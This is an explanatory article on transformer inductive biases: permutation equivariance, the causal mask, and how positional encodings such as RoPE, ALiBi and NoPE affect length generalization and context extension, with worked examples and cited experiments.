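# Inductive biases of transformers: which capabilities must be built in and which can be learned from data

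## What is an inductive bias, and what does a transformer assume before it sees any data?

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour some of the functions that fit its training data over others. The term comes from machine learning, where engineers fit a program to examples and then use it on new inputs. A transformer is the kind of neural network used in today's large language models and in most leading systems for images and speech. Like any neural network, it has a fixed design, called its architecture, and many adjustable numbers, called its weights, which are set during training. Some of what a transformer does follows from its architecture, whatever its weights. The rest depends on training, and researchers still disagree about how much each contributes to abilities such as grammar or arithmetic.

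### Why every learner needs a bias

Suppose a learner receives three examples: 1 goes to 1, 2 goes to 2, 3 goes to 4. The outputs might double each time, so that 4 goes to 8, or the steps between them might grow by one (add 1, add 2, add 3), so that 4 goes to 7. Both rules fit the examples, so a learner that answers 8 must be relying on something the examples don't contain.

Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, quote the definition that the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave in 1980: a bias is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. Mitchell also had a logical version, which Mijangos, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues (2025), in *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms*, restate. Let $D$ be the training data, $x$ a new input and $A(x,D)$ the learner's prediction. The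 bias is the smallest set of assumptions $B$ for which

$$(B \wedge D \wedge x) \vdash A(x, D),$$

that is, for which the prediction follows by deduction. In the example, "each output doubles the last" plus the three pairs entails 8. Nobody can write out such a list for a large neural network, so researchers usually describe its bias as a weighting over functions, heavier on some than on others.

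Counting the functions that fit a training set shows how much a learner depends on its inductive bias. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) labelled 8,000 of the 65,536 possible sixteen-bit strings using a hidden rule, which was whether eight chosen positions held an odd number of ones (the parity of those bits). The other 57,536 strings could have any labels, so $2^{57{,}536}$ functions agree with the training data, and exactly half of them assign "odd" to any given unseen string. A learner with no preference among these functions could only guess. Yet a small transformer and a plain feed-forward network both learned the rule and labelled the unseen strings correctly. Memorizing the 8,000 examples would have fitted the training data just as well, so both networks must have had a bias toward something like parity.

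No inductive bias helps on every problem. The no-free-lunch theorems, which Gordon and desJardins summarize, show that no learner beats another when performance is averaged uniformly over all possible problems. Real problems are a very unrepresentative sample of the possible ones, and a bias helps to the extent that it matches them.

### Hard limits and soft preferences

A learner that can only draw straight lines will never fit the three points above, however many examples it gets. That is a hard limit: the function lies outside what the learner can represent. Now give the learner polynomials up to degree fifteen, but charge it for using the high powers. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, writes the quantity to minimize as

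$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\log p(y \mid f(x,w)) + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1,$$

where $w_j$ is the coefficient of $x^j$. The left-hand term measures misfit. The sum is a penalty that grows with the power, so training resorts to $x^{12}$ only if the data insist on it, and data that lie on a line produce a line. This is a soft preference. Wilson fitted three regression problems at various training sizes with a degree-two polynomial, a free degree-fifteen one and the penalized degree-fifteen one, and the penalized version matched or beat the other two throughout.

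Wilson concludes that hard constraints are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. The argument is strong when there is enough data to correct a wrong preference. It is weaker for inputs unlike anything in training, because a hard constraint still holds there and a preference may not.

In a neural network, hard limits concern expressivity (which functions some setting of the weights can compute), and soft preferences concern learnability (which functions training finds, and from how many examples). A failed experiment alone doesn't show whether the cause is a hard limit or a soft preference. Establishing a hard limit requires a proof, but a single working set of weights, even a handwritten one, is enough to refute a claimed limit.

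### Where biases come from

In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) argue that a network's starting weights are an important source of inductive bias. Architecture gets most of the attention, but they also list the data representation, the error metric and the training algorithm as sources. They applied meta-learning to 430 models of four architectures, tuning the starting weights and learning rates over many related tasks until a network could learn a new one in a single update. In one task, the networks had to infer a concept from five pictures. After ordinary training from random weights, accuracy ranged from 63.5% for a plain feed-forward network to 71.7% for a convolutional one. With meta-learned starting weights, it ranged from 82.3% to 85.8%, so much of the gap between architectures had closed. But every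 architecture failed badly on tasks far from those in meta-training.

The training objective matters too. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, recall that recurrent networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a rule about word order, whereas language models later trained on the same data with a more realistic objective learned the rule about phrase structure. Input format has an effect as well, since transformers learn to add more easily when the digits of the numbers are reversed. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, also count data augmentation and the order of training examples as sources of inductive bias.

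*What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) reserves "inductive bias" for bias from the architecture and uses "implicit bias" for bias from the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Mitchell's definition of inductive bias covers both.

### The transformer, step by step

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The paper's English–German system had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. A learned table turns each token into a vector, which in this paper is a list of 512 numbers. The model then adds a positional encoding, a second vector that depends on the token's place in the sequence.

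Next comes attention, the only step in which information moves between positions. From each token's vector the network computes three more by multiplying with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. The query of one position meets the key of every position in a dot product, which gives a score for each pair. A function called softmax turns one position's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output at that position is the average of all the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked as rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$,

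$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V .$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of dimensions in a key. Dot products of high-dimensional vectors tend to be large, and large scores push softmax into a region where its gradients are very small, which slows learning. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores smaller. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight of these operations, called heads, in parallel on 64-dimensional vectors so that different heads could attend to different information.

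After attention, a small feed-forward network processes each position separately, with the same weights everywhere:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2 .$$

A residual connection around each of the two steps adds the step's input to its output. Attention and the feed-forward network together make one layer. The original model stacked six layers in its encoder, which reads the source sentence, and six in its decoder, which writes the translation. After the last layer, a final softmax gives a probability to each possible next token.

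A model that predicts the next token must not have access to it in advance. The decoder therefore has a causal mask, which sets the score for every later position to $-\infty$ before the softmax, so those positions get zero weight. GPT-style language models keep only the masked decoder.

A single pass is one run of a transformer from input to answer, and the number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can take. A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and reading them back as input. The network runs again for each new token, so the amount of sequential computation grows with the length of the text. A proof that no single pass can compute some function therefore leaves open whether the same network can compute it with a chain of thought.

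### Three tokens and no order

Without positional encodings and the mask, attention gives each token the same output whatever order the tokens are in. Suppose each word in "dog bites man" is represented by a single number instead of a vector, to simplify the arithmetic. Dog is 1, bites is 0 and man is 2, and each word's query, key and value all equal its number. The scores for "man" are 2 × 1, 2 × 0 and 2 × 2. Softmax turns them into weights of about 0.117, 0.016 and 0.867, and the weighted average of the values is 1.85. The same calculation gives 1.58 for "dog" and 1.00 for "bites".

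Reversing the sentence to "man bites dog" leaves the three keys unchanged, so "man" still gets 1.85, "dog" 1.58 and "bites" 1.00. The outputs change places with the words but are otherwise the same, so no later layer can determine who bit whom.

This property is permutation equivariance. In general a function $f$ is equivariant to a transformation if transforming the input transforms the output in the corresponding way, $f(Px) = Pf(x)$; it is invariant if the output stays the same. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives a short proof for attention. Reordering the tokens with a permutation matrix $P$ turns $Q$, $K$ and $V$ into $PQ$, $PK$ and $PV$. The score matrix $S = QK^T/\sqrt{d_k}$ becomes $PSP^T$, and since softmax works row by row,

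$$\text{softmax}(PSP^T)\,PV = P\,\text{softmax}(S)\,P^TP\,V = P\,\text{softmax}(S)\,V ,$$

because $P^TP$ is the identity. The feed-forward step treats all positions alike, so the whole stack inherits the property.

The causal mask makes self-attention sensitive to word order, as *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proved. With the mask on, "dog" at the start of the sentence can attend only to itself and gets 1.00, while "dog" at the end attends to all three words and gets 1.58. The last token attends to everything with or without the mask, so after a single masked layer its output doesn't depend on the order of the words before it: "man" gets 1.85 in both "dog bites man" and "bites dog man". The outputs differ after a second layer, because the earlier words now carry different numbers (1.00 and 0.50 in "dog bites man", 0.00 and 0.73 in "bites dog man"). Repeating the same operation gives "man"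 1.63 in the first sentence and 1.68 in the second.

A causal transformer can learn some order-dependent tasks without positional encodings. In *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (2024), a six-layer causal model learned three-digit addition almost perfectly both with and without them. Designers still nearly always include an encoding, and the type they choose affects the model's inductive bias. For example, an encoding that depends only on relative distance makes attention equivariant to shifts.

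### What other networks take for granted

A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, computes each output from a small window of the input and applies the same weights at every position. It assumes that nearby pixels are related (locality) and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs, so shifting the image shifts the output. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and summarizes the earlier tokens in a fixed-size state. It assumes that the same update rule works at every step. Information from 500 tokens back must survive 500 updates to that state, whereas a transformer can retrieve it in one step.

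| | Convolutional | Recurrent | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one position can draw on in a layer | a small window around it | the current token and the previous state | every position, or itself and every earlier one under a causal mask |
| Where the same weights apply | every place in the grid | every time step | every position and every pair of positions |
| Source of order | the grid | the sequence of steps | positional encoding, mask, or both |
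| Longest path between two of $n$ positions | about $\log_k n$ layers with spaced-out windows of width $k$ | $n$ steps | one layer |

The transformer's main structural assumption is that its input is a set, and designers then add order. This assumption helps a lot when the input really is a set. Battaglia and colleagues give the example of predicting the centre of mass of some planets. A fully connected network that has learned the answer for one ordering of the planets may have to learn it again for the others, and eight planets have 40,320 orderings. A network built on permutation symmetry treats all the orderings as one case.

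### Does a transformer have no inductive bias?

People often say that transformers have little or no inductive bias. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) states this more carefully, saying that the architecture makes few assumptions about the structure of its data, which makes it flexible but also prone to overfitting on small data sets. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) reports that, in vision, "large scale training trumps inductive bias". In both papers, the bias that transformers lack is the locality of convolutional networks.

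Before it sees any data, a transformer already makes a strong assumption, permutation equivariance, and it also favors some functions over others. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) measured sensitivity, or how readily a function's output changes when one input bit flips. Untrained transformers with random weights favored low-sensitivity functions more than recurrent networks did. When trained on functions that depend on only a few of their input bits, with some labels wrong, transformers generalized almost perfectly while LSTMs (a common type of recurrent network) overfitted.

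This preference can make sensitive functions harder to learn. Parity is about as sensitive as a function can be, since flipping any relevant bit changes the answer. In Paren's experiments, transformers coped better with noise than plain feed-forward networks but struggled more as the parity grew longer. Some of this difference may come from the setup, since Paren's transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and only they used weight decay and dropout, two techniques against overfitting. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), which compares transformers with LSTMs, similarly reports that the preference for simple functions protects a trained transformer from noisy inputs but can keep one trained on noisy inputs from finding the true function.

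### How to measure a bias

The most direct way to measure an inductive bias is to count the examples a learner needs to reach a set standard, a number called its sample complexity. A learner whose bias suits the task needs fewer. Bencomo and colleagues cite a network that learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples when it started from meta-learned weights, while the same architecture needed roughly 20,000 without them.

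The count can mislead if the training budget is fixed. Paren trained a transformer for 10,000 steps on an 18-bit parity task. With 8,000 examples it reached 75.7% on new strings, but with 80,000 it did no better than chance and had not fitted its training data. After 100,000 steps on the larger set, it reached 100%. More data had slowed the optimization, so the short run alone would have been misleading about what the network could learn from 80,000 examples.

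A more revealing test is to train on data that two rules fit and see which one the network follows, as in the 7-or-8 example. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, trained networks on a single example, such as a string of forty a's whose correct response was forty b's. They then tested whether the network answered 35 a's with 35 b's, which would mean it counted, or with forty, which would mean it had memorized the response. They repeated each experiment with 100 random seeds. LSTMs counted in at least 99% of runs when the training example had length forty, but never when it had length ten. Transformers memorized in over 97% of runs at every length. In another task, the training strings left open whether the answer was the middle symbol of a nested string or the symbol at a fixed place from the start. Transformers followed the nested rule in 69% of runs and the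 fixed-place rule in none, while convolutional networks always followed the fixed-place rule. These were one-layer networks trained from scratch, so little can be inferred from the percentages about a modern language model, but the method can be used on networks of any size.

The third approach is to test outside the training range. Success on inputs longer than any in training is called length generalization. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, trained transformers to copy sequences of two to ten tokens and tested them on sixteen to twenty. Copying is a very simple task, but the standard design failed completely. ALiBi, a positional scheme that penalizes attention to distant tokens, gave some accuracy on somewhat longer sequences, and adjusting the network's nonlinear functions for this purpose gave more. The training sequences also fit a rule that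 copies only up to ten tokens, so the failure is evidence about the transformer's inductive bias. It does not show that a transformer cannot represent copying at length twenty.

### Built in and learned

A property is built in if it holds for every setting of the weights. Permutation equivariance of unmasked attention is built in, and so is a causal model's inability to draw on later tokens. An ability is learned if it depends on the values that training gave the weights. The network from the copying experiment learned to copy ten tokens, but the attention mechanism it uses to move them around is built in.

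Many cases fall between built-in and learned. In data augmentation, engineers add shifted or rotated copies of the training images. They supply the assumption that position does not matter, but the network still has to learn it from those examples, and it may not hold beyond the range of the copies. The assumption counts as learned, although people designed the data. Similarly, writing the digits of a sum in reverse puts the units first, where carrying starts, but the network's weights still do the addition.

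When a language model uses a calculator program to multiply, the exactness is built into the calculator, and the model has learned when to call it and what to send. Whether the model can multiply then depends on whether the calculator counts as part of the model.

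## How does the encoding of token order change what a transformer learns?

Attention without a mask treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" alike, so designers have to encode word order some other way. Whatever method they choose changes the score between a query and a key. The choice affects which attention patterns a model learns easily, and it strongly influences how the model handles texts longer than those it was trained on. In the formulas below, the query is at position $t$ and the key is at position $i$, a distance of $t-i$.

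### Adding positions to the input or to the score

The original method, absolute position embeddings (APE), gives each position $j$ a vector $p_j$, which the model adds to the token's own vector $e_j$ before the first layer. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, multiply out the resulting score. With $W$ standing for the product of the query and key matrices, it is

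$$(e_t+p_t)^T W (e_i+p_i) = e_t^T W e_i + e_t^T W p_i + p_t^T W e_i + p_t^T W p_i .$$

The last term depends on $t$ and $i$ separately, not just on the distance between them. If training sets the position vectors freely, a head that attends to the previous token has to match position 5 with position 4, position 6 with position 5, and so on. The formula does not guarantee that a head that learns one of these matches will also make the others.

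GPT-3 used a learned table of this kind, with one row per position up to a fixed maximum. Vaswani and colleagues filled the vectors with waves instead. Entries $2c$ and $2c+1$ of $p_j$ are

$$\sin\!\left(\frac{j}{10000^{2c/d}}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\!\left(\frac{j}{10000^{2c/d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the vector. The waves range from fast to very slow, and the formula gives a vector for any position, however large.

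Relative methods leave the token vectors unchanged and add a number $b(t,i)$ to the attention score. *Functional Interpolation for Relative Positions Improves Long Context Transformers* (Li, You and colleagues, 2023) shows that several popular schemes fit this formula and differ only in $b$. T5, a Google language model from 2019, learns the values of $b$ during training, 32 of them in its original setting. Distances 0 to 15 each have their own value, longer distances share values in increasingly wide groups (40 and 45 share one, for example), and all distances from 128 up share the last value.

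ALiBi learns nothing and simply charges for distance:

$$b(t,i) = -m\,(t-i).$$

The slope $m$ is a constant that differs between heads, and with eight heads the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. Since softmax exponentiates the scores, a token ten places back keeps less than 1% of its weight in the steepest head, before normalization, and 96% in the shallowest. This gives the heads a soft preference for recent tokens that strong enough content can override. Kerple, a related scheme, replaces the straight line with a learned logarithmic or power curve. Li and colleagues let a tiny network learn the whole function. Its input is the distance divided by the query's position, which stays between 0 and 1 at any length.

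### Rotary embeddings

Rotary position embeddings (RoPE), the usual choice in today's large language models, rotate the query and key vectors and add nothing. The model takes each vector's coordinates in pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. At position $j$ it turns that point through an angle $j\theta$, with a fixed $\theta$ for each pair. Write $R(\alpha)$ for a rotation by $\alpha$. For one pair, the score between query $q$ and key $k$ becomes

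$$\big(R(t\theta)\,q\big)^T \big(R(i\theta)\,k\big) = q^T R(t\theta)^T R(i\theta)\,k = q^T R\big((i-t)\theta\big)\,k .$$

The last step holds because transposing a rotation reverses it and successive rotations add their angles. The positions now enter only through $i-t$. The full score is a sum over pairs, so it too is built to depend only on content and distance.

If vectors rotate by $\theta = 30°$ per position and the query and key both start as (1, 0), a key at position 3 turns through 90° and becomes (0, 1), while a query at position 5 turns through 150° and becomes (−0.87, 0.50). Their dot product is 0.50. If both move 100 places along, the key at position 103 turns through 3,090°, which is eight full turns plus 210°, and becomes (−0.87, −0.50). The query at position 105 ends at 270° and becomes (0, −1). The dot product is still 0.50 because the angle between the two vectors is still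 60°.

An attention head can use the rotation in rotary position embedding (RoPE) to pick out tokens at a particular distance. Suppose each position adds 30° of rotation, and the head's keys point 60° ahead of its queries before any rotation. A key two positions back then lines up exactly with the query and scores 1, while keys one or three positions back score 0.87. But a key fourteen positions back also scores 1, because twelve steps of 30° make a full turn. Real models avoid such ties by rotating different pairs of dimensions by different angles, which shrink geometrically from pair to pair. Wu, Du and Peng (2026) calculate in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope* that, in a typical head with Llama 3's settings, the fastest pair makes more than 5,215 full turns over 32,768 tokens and the slowest makes about a hundredth of one. The fast pairs distinguish neighbouring tokens from each other, and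 the slow pairs distinguish nearby tokens from distant ones.

### What the causal mask supplies by itself

A transformer with no explicit positional encoding (NoPE) can still compute each token's position if it has a causal mask. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved this by giving explicit weights. In their construction, every text begins with a special start token, and the key matrix makes all keys identical. All attention scores are then equal, so the token at position $t$ gives weight $1/t$ to itself and to each earlier token. The value is 1 for the start token and 0 for every other token, so the weighted average is $1/t$, which a sufficiently wide feed-forward network can convert into $t$.

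Later layers can turn these absolute positions into distances. If a query contains $(1, -t)$ and a key contains $(i, 1)$, their dot product is $i - t$, plus the content's contribution. The $i - t$ term equals ALiBi's penalty with a slope of one, even though the designer supplied no position encoding.

The proof shows what the model can express, but training may not find these weights. When Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the attention patterns of trained models, NoPE's patterns were most like those of T5's learned bias and least like those of APE and RoPE. The signal in the construction also weakens as sequences get longer, since $1/1000$ and $1/1001$ differ by about one millionth.

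| Scheme | What it does | Past the training length |
|---|---|---|
| Learned APE | adds a learned vector to each token | the vectors are untrained |
| Sinusoidal APE | adds a vector of fixed waves | vectors exist, but the model has not met them |
| T5 bias | adds a learned number for each range of distances | all far distances share one number |
| ALiBi | subtracts a fixed slope times the distance | the penalty keeps growing |
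| RoPE | rotates queries and keys | old distances score as before, new ones bring new angles |
| NoPE | nothing; the mask gives $1/t$ | $1/t$ keeps shrinking |

### Positions that training never reached

A learned position table fails past the training length because the rows for later positions are never trained. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (Singh, Mishra and Raut, 2026) gives a short proof. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the error changes when that weight changes. If no training sequence has more than 16 tokens, row 20 of the table never enters the computation, so its gradient is zero at every step. The row keeps its random starting values or, if training uses weight decay, shrinks toward zero, and in both cases it contains no information about the task.

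Without weight decay, the position vectors beyond the training length had nearly the same norm as the trained ones (8.08 against 8.18). Mild weight decay shrank their norm to 0.20. Accuracy on sequences longer than those in training was 0.08 to 0.10 in both cases, where guessing gives 0.05. Interpolating the table of position vectors, reusing its last row and rescaling the position indices each left accuracy at chance.

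Models with learned position tables can lose accuracy even within the trained range. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, shifted the position numbers of 33 public language models without changing the text. Such shifts happen in ordinary use, for instance when a server pads a short prompt on the left to match a longer one. Each model answered 3,000 items, including copying words, adding small numbers and looking up stored values. Shifting all positions by 256, still within the trained context, lowered the accuracy of the twelve models with learned tables by 0.13 to 0.52. The 21 models with RoPE or ALiBi changed 40 of 948,000 answers across all the shifts that kept the distances between tokens intact.

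The models with learned position tables were GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT, all older than most of the RoPE models, so age and training could account for some of the differences in skill. Age and training don't explain the shift result, because that test compared each model with itself. In exact arithmetic, the shift has no effect on a RoPE model's output. The models with learned tables had to learn to ignore the shift from data, and they did so only partly.

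The guarantee holds only with precise arithmetic and only for shifts that keep the distances between tokens the same. With 16-bit numbers, the ALiBi models, all from the BLOOM family, lost 0.28 to 0.36 in accuracy at a shift of 1,024, because BLOOM's code computes the penalty from absolute positions and the rounding error grows with them. When Zhang and colleagues kept the start of the prompt in place and moved the rest 64 positions later, answers changed under all three encodings, and accuracy changed by up to 0.44.

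### The puzzle of 2023

Kazemnejad and colleagues found that RoPE models handled longer inputs poorly, even though RoPE scores depend only on distance. They trained models of about 107 million weights from scratch on ten tasks, including copying, reversing, addition, sorting and parity. The training examples had lengths up to 20 and the test examples up to 40. All five encodings did almost perfectly on most tasks at the trained lengths. On longer inputs, NoPE and T5's bias ranked best, ALiBi came in the middle, and sinusoidal APE and RoPE did poorly, with RoPE only marginally ahead of APE. Letting the models write out intermediate steps helped only with addition, so the encoding still mattered when models used a chain of thought.

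Kazemnejad and colleagues saw a similar pattern in three larger models, each with 1.3 billion weights, which they trained on program code with contexts of 1,024 tokens. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. On files of 1,250 to 1,500 tokens, RoPE had the best perplexity at the trained length, 2.56 against 2.62 for NoPE. With 1,200 tokens of context, RoPE's perplexity rose to 3.51, while NoPE's fell to 2.57. The perplexity of NoPE and ALiBi stayed low up to about 1,800 tokens. They warn that perplexity can make ALiBi look better than it is, because most words in ordinary text depend on nearby words, so a model can ignore distant words and still predict well.

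One possible cause is that long test inputs contain position values that were not used in training. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, tested this by training on short sequences with positions from the whole range. For each batch, they drew random positions from 1 to 2,048, sorted them and used them in place of 1, 2, 3 and so on. This preserves the order of the tokens but not the exact distances between them. For example, a five-token string might have positions 12, 340, 341, 900 and 1,777.

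"Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers" tests an encoding that gives tokens random positions, in increasing order, from a range longer than the training sequences. The models were trained on lengths up to 40 and tested on lengths from 41 to 500, across 15 tasks. The best randomized encoding beat the best ordinary one by 12 points on average. Randomizing a relative encoding raised accuracy from 58.3% to 95.1% at reversing a string, and from 54.0% to 100% at finding the missing symbol in a duplicated string. Accuracy on parity stayed near chance (50%) under every encoding, so unfamiliar positions were not the only obstacle. The method also requires the designer to choose a maximum length in advance. Other encodings are built for a single kind of task, such as one for arithmetic that gives digits of the same place value the same position.

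### When the distance stays fixed

Singh and colleagues studied this question with a task in which only the distance between tokens matters. Their model had a single attention head and no feed-forward network. It took a string of random tokens from a vocabulary of 20 as input and had to output the token a fixed number of places before the last one. The training strings had 8 to 16 tokens, and the test strings had up to 48.

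With an offset of one, RoPE's accuracy, averaged over eight runs, fell from 1.00 to 0.83 as the length grew to 48. The learned position table scored 1.00 within the training range and about 0.07 outside it. With an offset of two, RoPE's accuracy stayed at 1.00 even at length 48. The RoPE head's average attention peaked at the correct offset in every run and at every length.

The trained head works much like the worked example above. Its keys share one direction and its queries share another, and for offsets of two or more the angles between them line the two up at the required distance. Shift equivariance then keeps that peak in place at length 48. It does not rule out a higher score at a distance that appears only in longer strings, so something in training has to prevent that, and softmax seems to do so. When Singh and colleagues replaced softmax with unnormalized scores, a RoPE head of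 the same size reached 0.96 in range and 0.07 at length 48. That head had fitted the trained distances and left the scores at other distances more or less arbitrary.

The slow decay comes from softmax as well. Let $\bar r$ be the average, over the $L-1$ other tokens, of $e$ raised to (that token's score minus the target's score). Dividing the softmax formula through by the target's term gives the target's weight

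$$a(L) = \frac{1}{1 + (L-1)\,\bar r}.$$

Each extra token adds a little to the softmax denominator and so lowers the target's attention weight $a$, an effect Singh and colleagues call dilution. If every competitor scores five points below the target, the target gets 0.91 of the weight in a string of 16 tokens, 0.76 in one of 48 and 0.13 in one of 1,000. The head still ranks the right token first, but that token contributes less and less to its output. In the experiments, $1/a$ grew about three times as fast with length at offset one as at offset two, which fits the difference in accuracy. Wider heads diluted more slowly because they have more rotation angles and form a sharper peak. Splitting the same width among four heads made dilution worse.

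ALiBi reached about 0.97 with an offset of one but only 0.11 to 0.13 with an offset of two, where it kept attending to the token one place back. Its penalty is a straight line, so its highest point is at one end of the range. Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, prove from this that a lone ALiBi head cannot use position alone to favour any token strictly between the first and the current one. That includes the previous token, so the head also relies on content to attend to it, learning to give its own position a low score. T5's bias could select either offset but diluted faster, falling to 0.44, because its far distances share one value.

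These are small models on an artificial task. Singh and colleagues repeated the comparison with a two-layer, four-head transformer that had to shift a whole string by three places. At length 48, RoPE still scored 1.00, while the learned table's score fell to 0.37, roughly the share of positions inside the training range.

### When the distance varies

Nevermann and Gros (2026) got the opposite ranking in *Distance generalization in transformers*. They used eight-layer causal transformers with a fixed context of 256 tokens, so no test input had a position outside the trained range. Each sequence contained ten random tokens, a marker, some unrelated tokens, and a second marker, after which the model had to reproduce the ten random tokens. The gap between the markers was 15 to 25 tokens in training and up to 120 in testing.

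RoPE, ALiBi and NoPE all scored high on the trained gaps. On other gaps RoPE did worst and NoPE best, both when copying everything and when copying only the even numbers. The published curves show the best of five runs for each encoding, although Nevermann and Gros report that the runs differed little. Training on a wider range of gaps helped the models generalize further, with diminishing returns. NoPE's advantage depended on model size, because small NoPE models struggled to learn the task even at the trained gaps, where explicit encodings were more stable. Training on a second copying task with much longer gaps made NoPE and ALiBi worse on the gaps they already handled, but did not hurt RoPE.

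The tasks in the two studies require different rules. In one, attending two places back is correct at every length, and RoPE gives that rule the same score at every length, so learning it on short strings is enough. In the copying task, no fixed distance is correct. A head that attends to tokens 15 to 25 places back, or a little further, fits the training data but fails when the gap is 60. To succeed there, a model has to locate the source by content, for instance by finding the earlier marker, or by finding an earlier occurrence of the token it has just copied and attending to the token after it.

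For a single head that uses only relative position, Han and colleagues prove that a rule carries over to longer inputs only if the required distance settles on one value for nearly all late positions and the encoding can give that distance its highest score. Attending to the previous token meets both conditions. Copying a string of length $n$ does not, because each output token has to look back about $n$ places and $n$ grows. Reversing a string fails too, and formal theories of length generalization also class both tasks as hard. In 2,625 measurements on trained single-head models, the criterion separated the combinations of task and encoding that generalized from those that did not. However, a model that found its target by matching content generalized even where the theorem rules out a purely positional solution.

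This accounts for much of the 2023 puzzle, because Kazemnejad and colleagues included copying and reversing among their ten tasks. It doesn't explain why NoPE should do better than RoPE, since models using either can match content. The likely reason is that RoPE makes exact distances so easy to use that the model learns to rely on them when they fit the training data, while a NoPE model has only approximate information about distance and gains more from matching content. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) cites a similar finding by Jerad and colleagues, that RoPE in practice behaves like a lookup at a fixed distance and may impair length generalization. But Nevermann and Gros did not examine their models' attention heads, so this explanation is unconfirmed for their task.

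### Stretching models to long contexts

The computation attention requires grows with the square of the text length, so engineers often train a model mostly on shorter texts and then extend it to longer ones. RoPE must be adjusted for this extension despite its equivariance. A text of 30,000 tokens contains distances between tokens that do not occur in training texts of 2,000 tokens, and at those distances the slowly rotating pairs of coordinates reach new angles.

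Position interpolation compresses new positions into the range used in training. To extend the context from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens, the model multiplies every position by 1/16 before rotating. This keeps every angle within the trained range but leaves neighbouring tokens only a sixteenth of a step apart. In the earlier example, the 30° angle between them shrinks to less than 2°. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) notes that the method extended the LLaMA models' context to 32,000 tokens with little further training. Li and colleagues point out that it usually requires this extra training and a target length known in advance.

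YaRN, one of nine encodings compared in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), leaves the fast pairs, which separate neighbours, mostly unchanged and slows the others. It also adjusts the softmax temperature to sharpen attention, which counteracts dilution. According to *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, YaRN needed a tenth of the training tokens of earlier methods and reached a context length of 128,000 tokens, while LongRoPE, which stretches different pairs by different amounts in stages, reached two million. A variant called dynamic scaling sets the stretch from the length of the input, so nobody has to choose a target length beforehand.

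These methods keep a model's scores sensible at long range, but they don't ensure that the model uses distant text. To teach it to do so, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a further one to five billion tokens of training on long documents after rescaling. These methods also don't directly address position bias, the tendency of a model to use information better in some parts of its context than in others.

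Wu and colleagues argue that part of the difficulty lies in RoPE itself. For a fixed query and key at distance $m$, the score is a sum of waves,

$$S(m) = \mathrm{Re} \sum_n z_n\, e^{i m \omega_n},$$

where the content sets the coefficients $z_n$, the $\omega_n$ are the rotation speeds and $i$ is here the imaginary unit. Over a long context the fast waves behave like random noise. They can reverse a preference, so that a query for "country" favours "France" at one distance and "chair" at another, which Wu and colleagues call semantic reversal. The slow waves are steady but barely change from one token to the next, so a head that relies on them can't tell neighbours apart. Slowing the rotations, as the extension methods do, makes that second problem worse.

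As the context grows, telling neighbouring positions apart requires a larger share of fast waves, which raises the theory's lower bound on how often preferences reverse. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a given comparison must fail in one of these two ways beyond some length. The theorem covers one comparison in one head, and a model has many heads that can specialize, so it does not limit the context length of a whole model.

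They also measured both weaknesses in existing models across 49 long-context task settings. Reasoning tasks suffered mainly from reversals, and retrieval tasks from blurred positions. Rescaling the fast components to suit the task, without further training, raised accuracy by up to 20 points on Qwen3-8B and 25 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Even though these are the best cases, they suggest that models could perform a good deal better than they do with the usual rescaling.

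Another approach is to avoid large distances between tokens. In sliding-window attention, each token attends only to a fixed number of recent ones. *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (2026) combines this with a short cycle of rotation angles that repeats throughout the text. One version chooses rotation speeds that complete whole turns within the window, so the angles don't jump when the cycle restarts. The models stayed stable on texts longer than those they were trained on, while models using ordinary RoPE or its interpolations did not. The paper proposes testing larger models next.

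## What can a transformer compute in a single pass, whatever its training?

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence. A longer input adds positions, which the model processes in parallel, but no layers. If a task needs a chain of steps that grows with the input, each depending on the result of the last, the chain may not fit into a single pass, whatever the weights.

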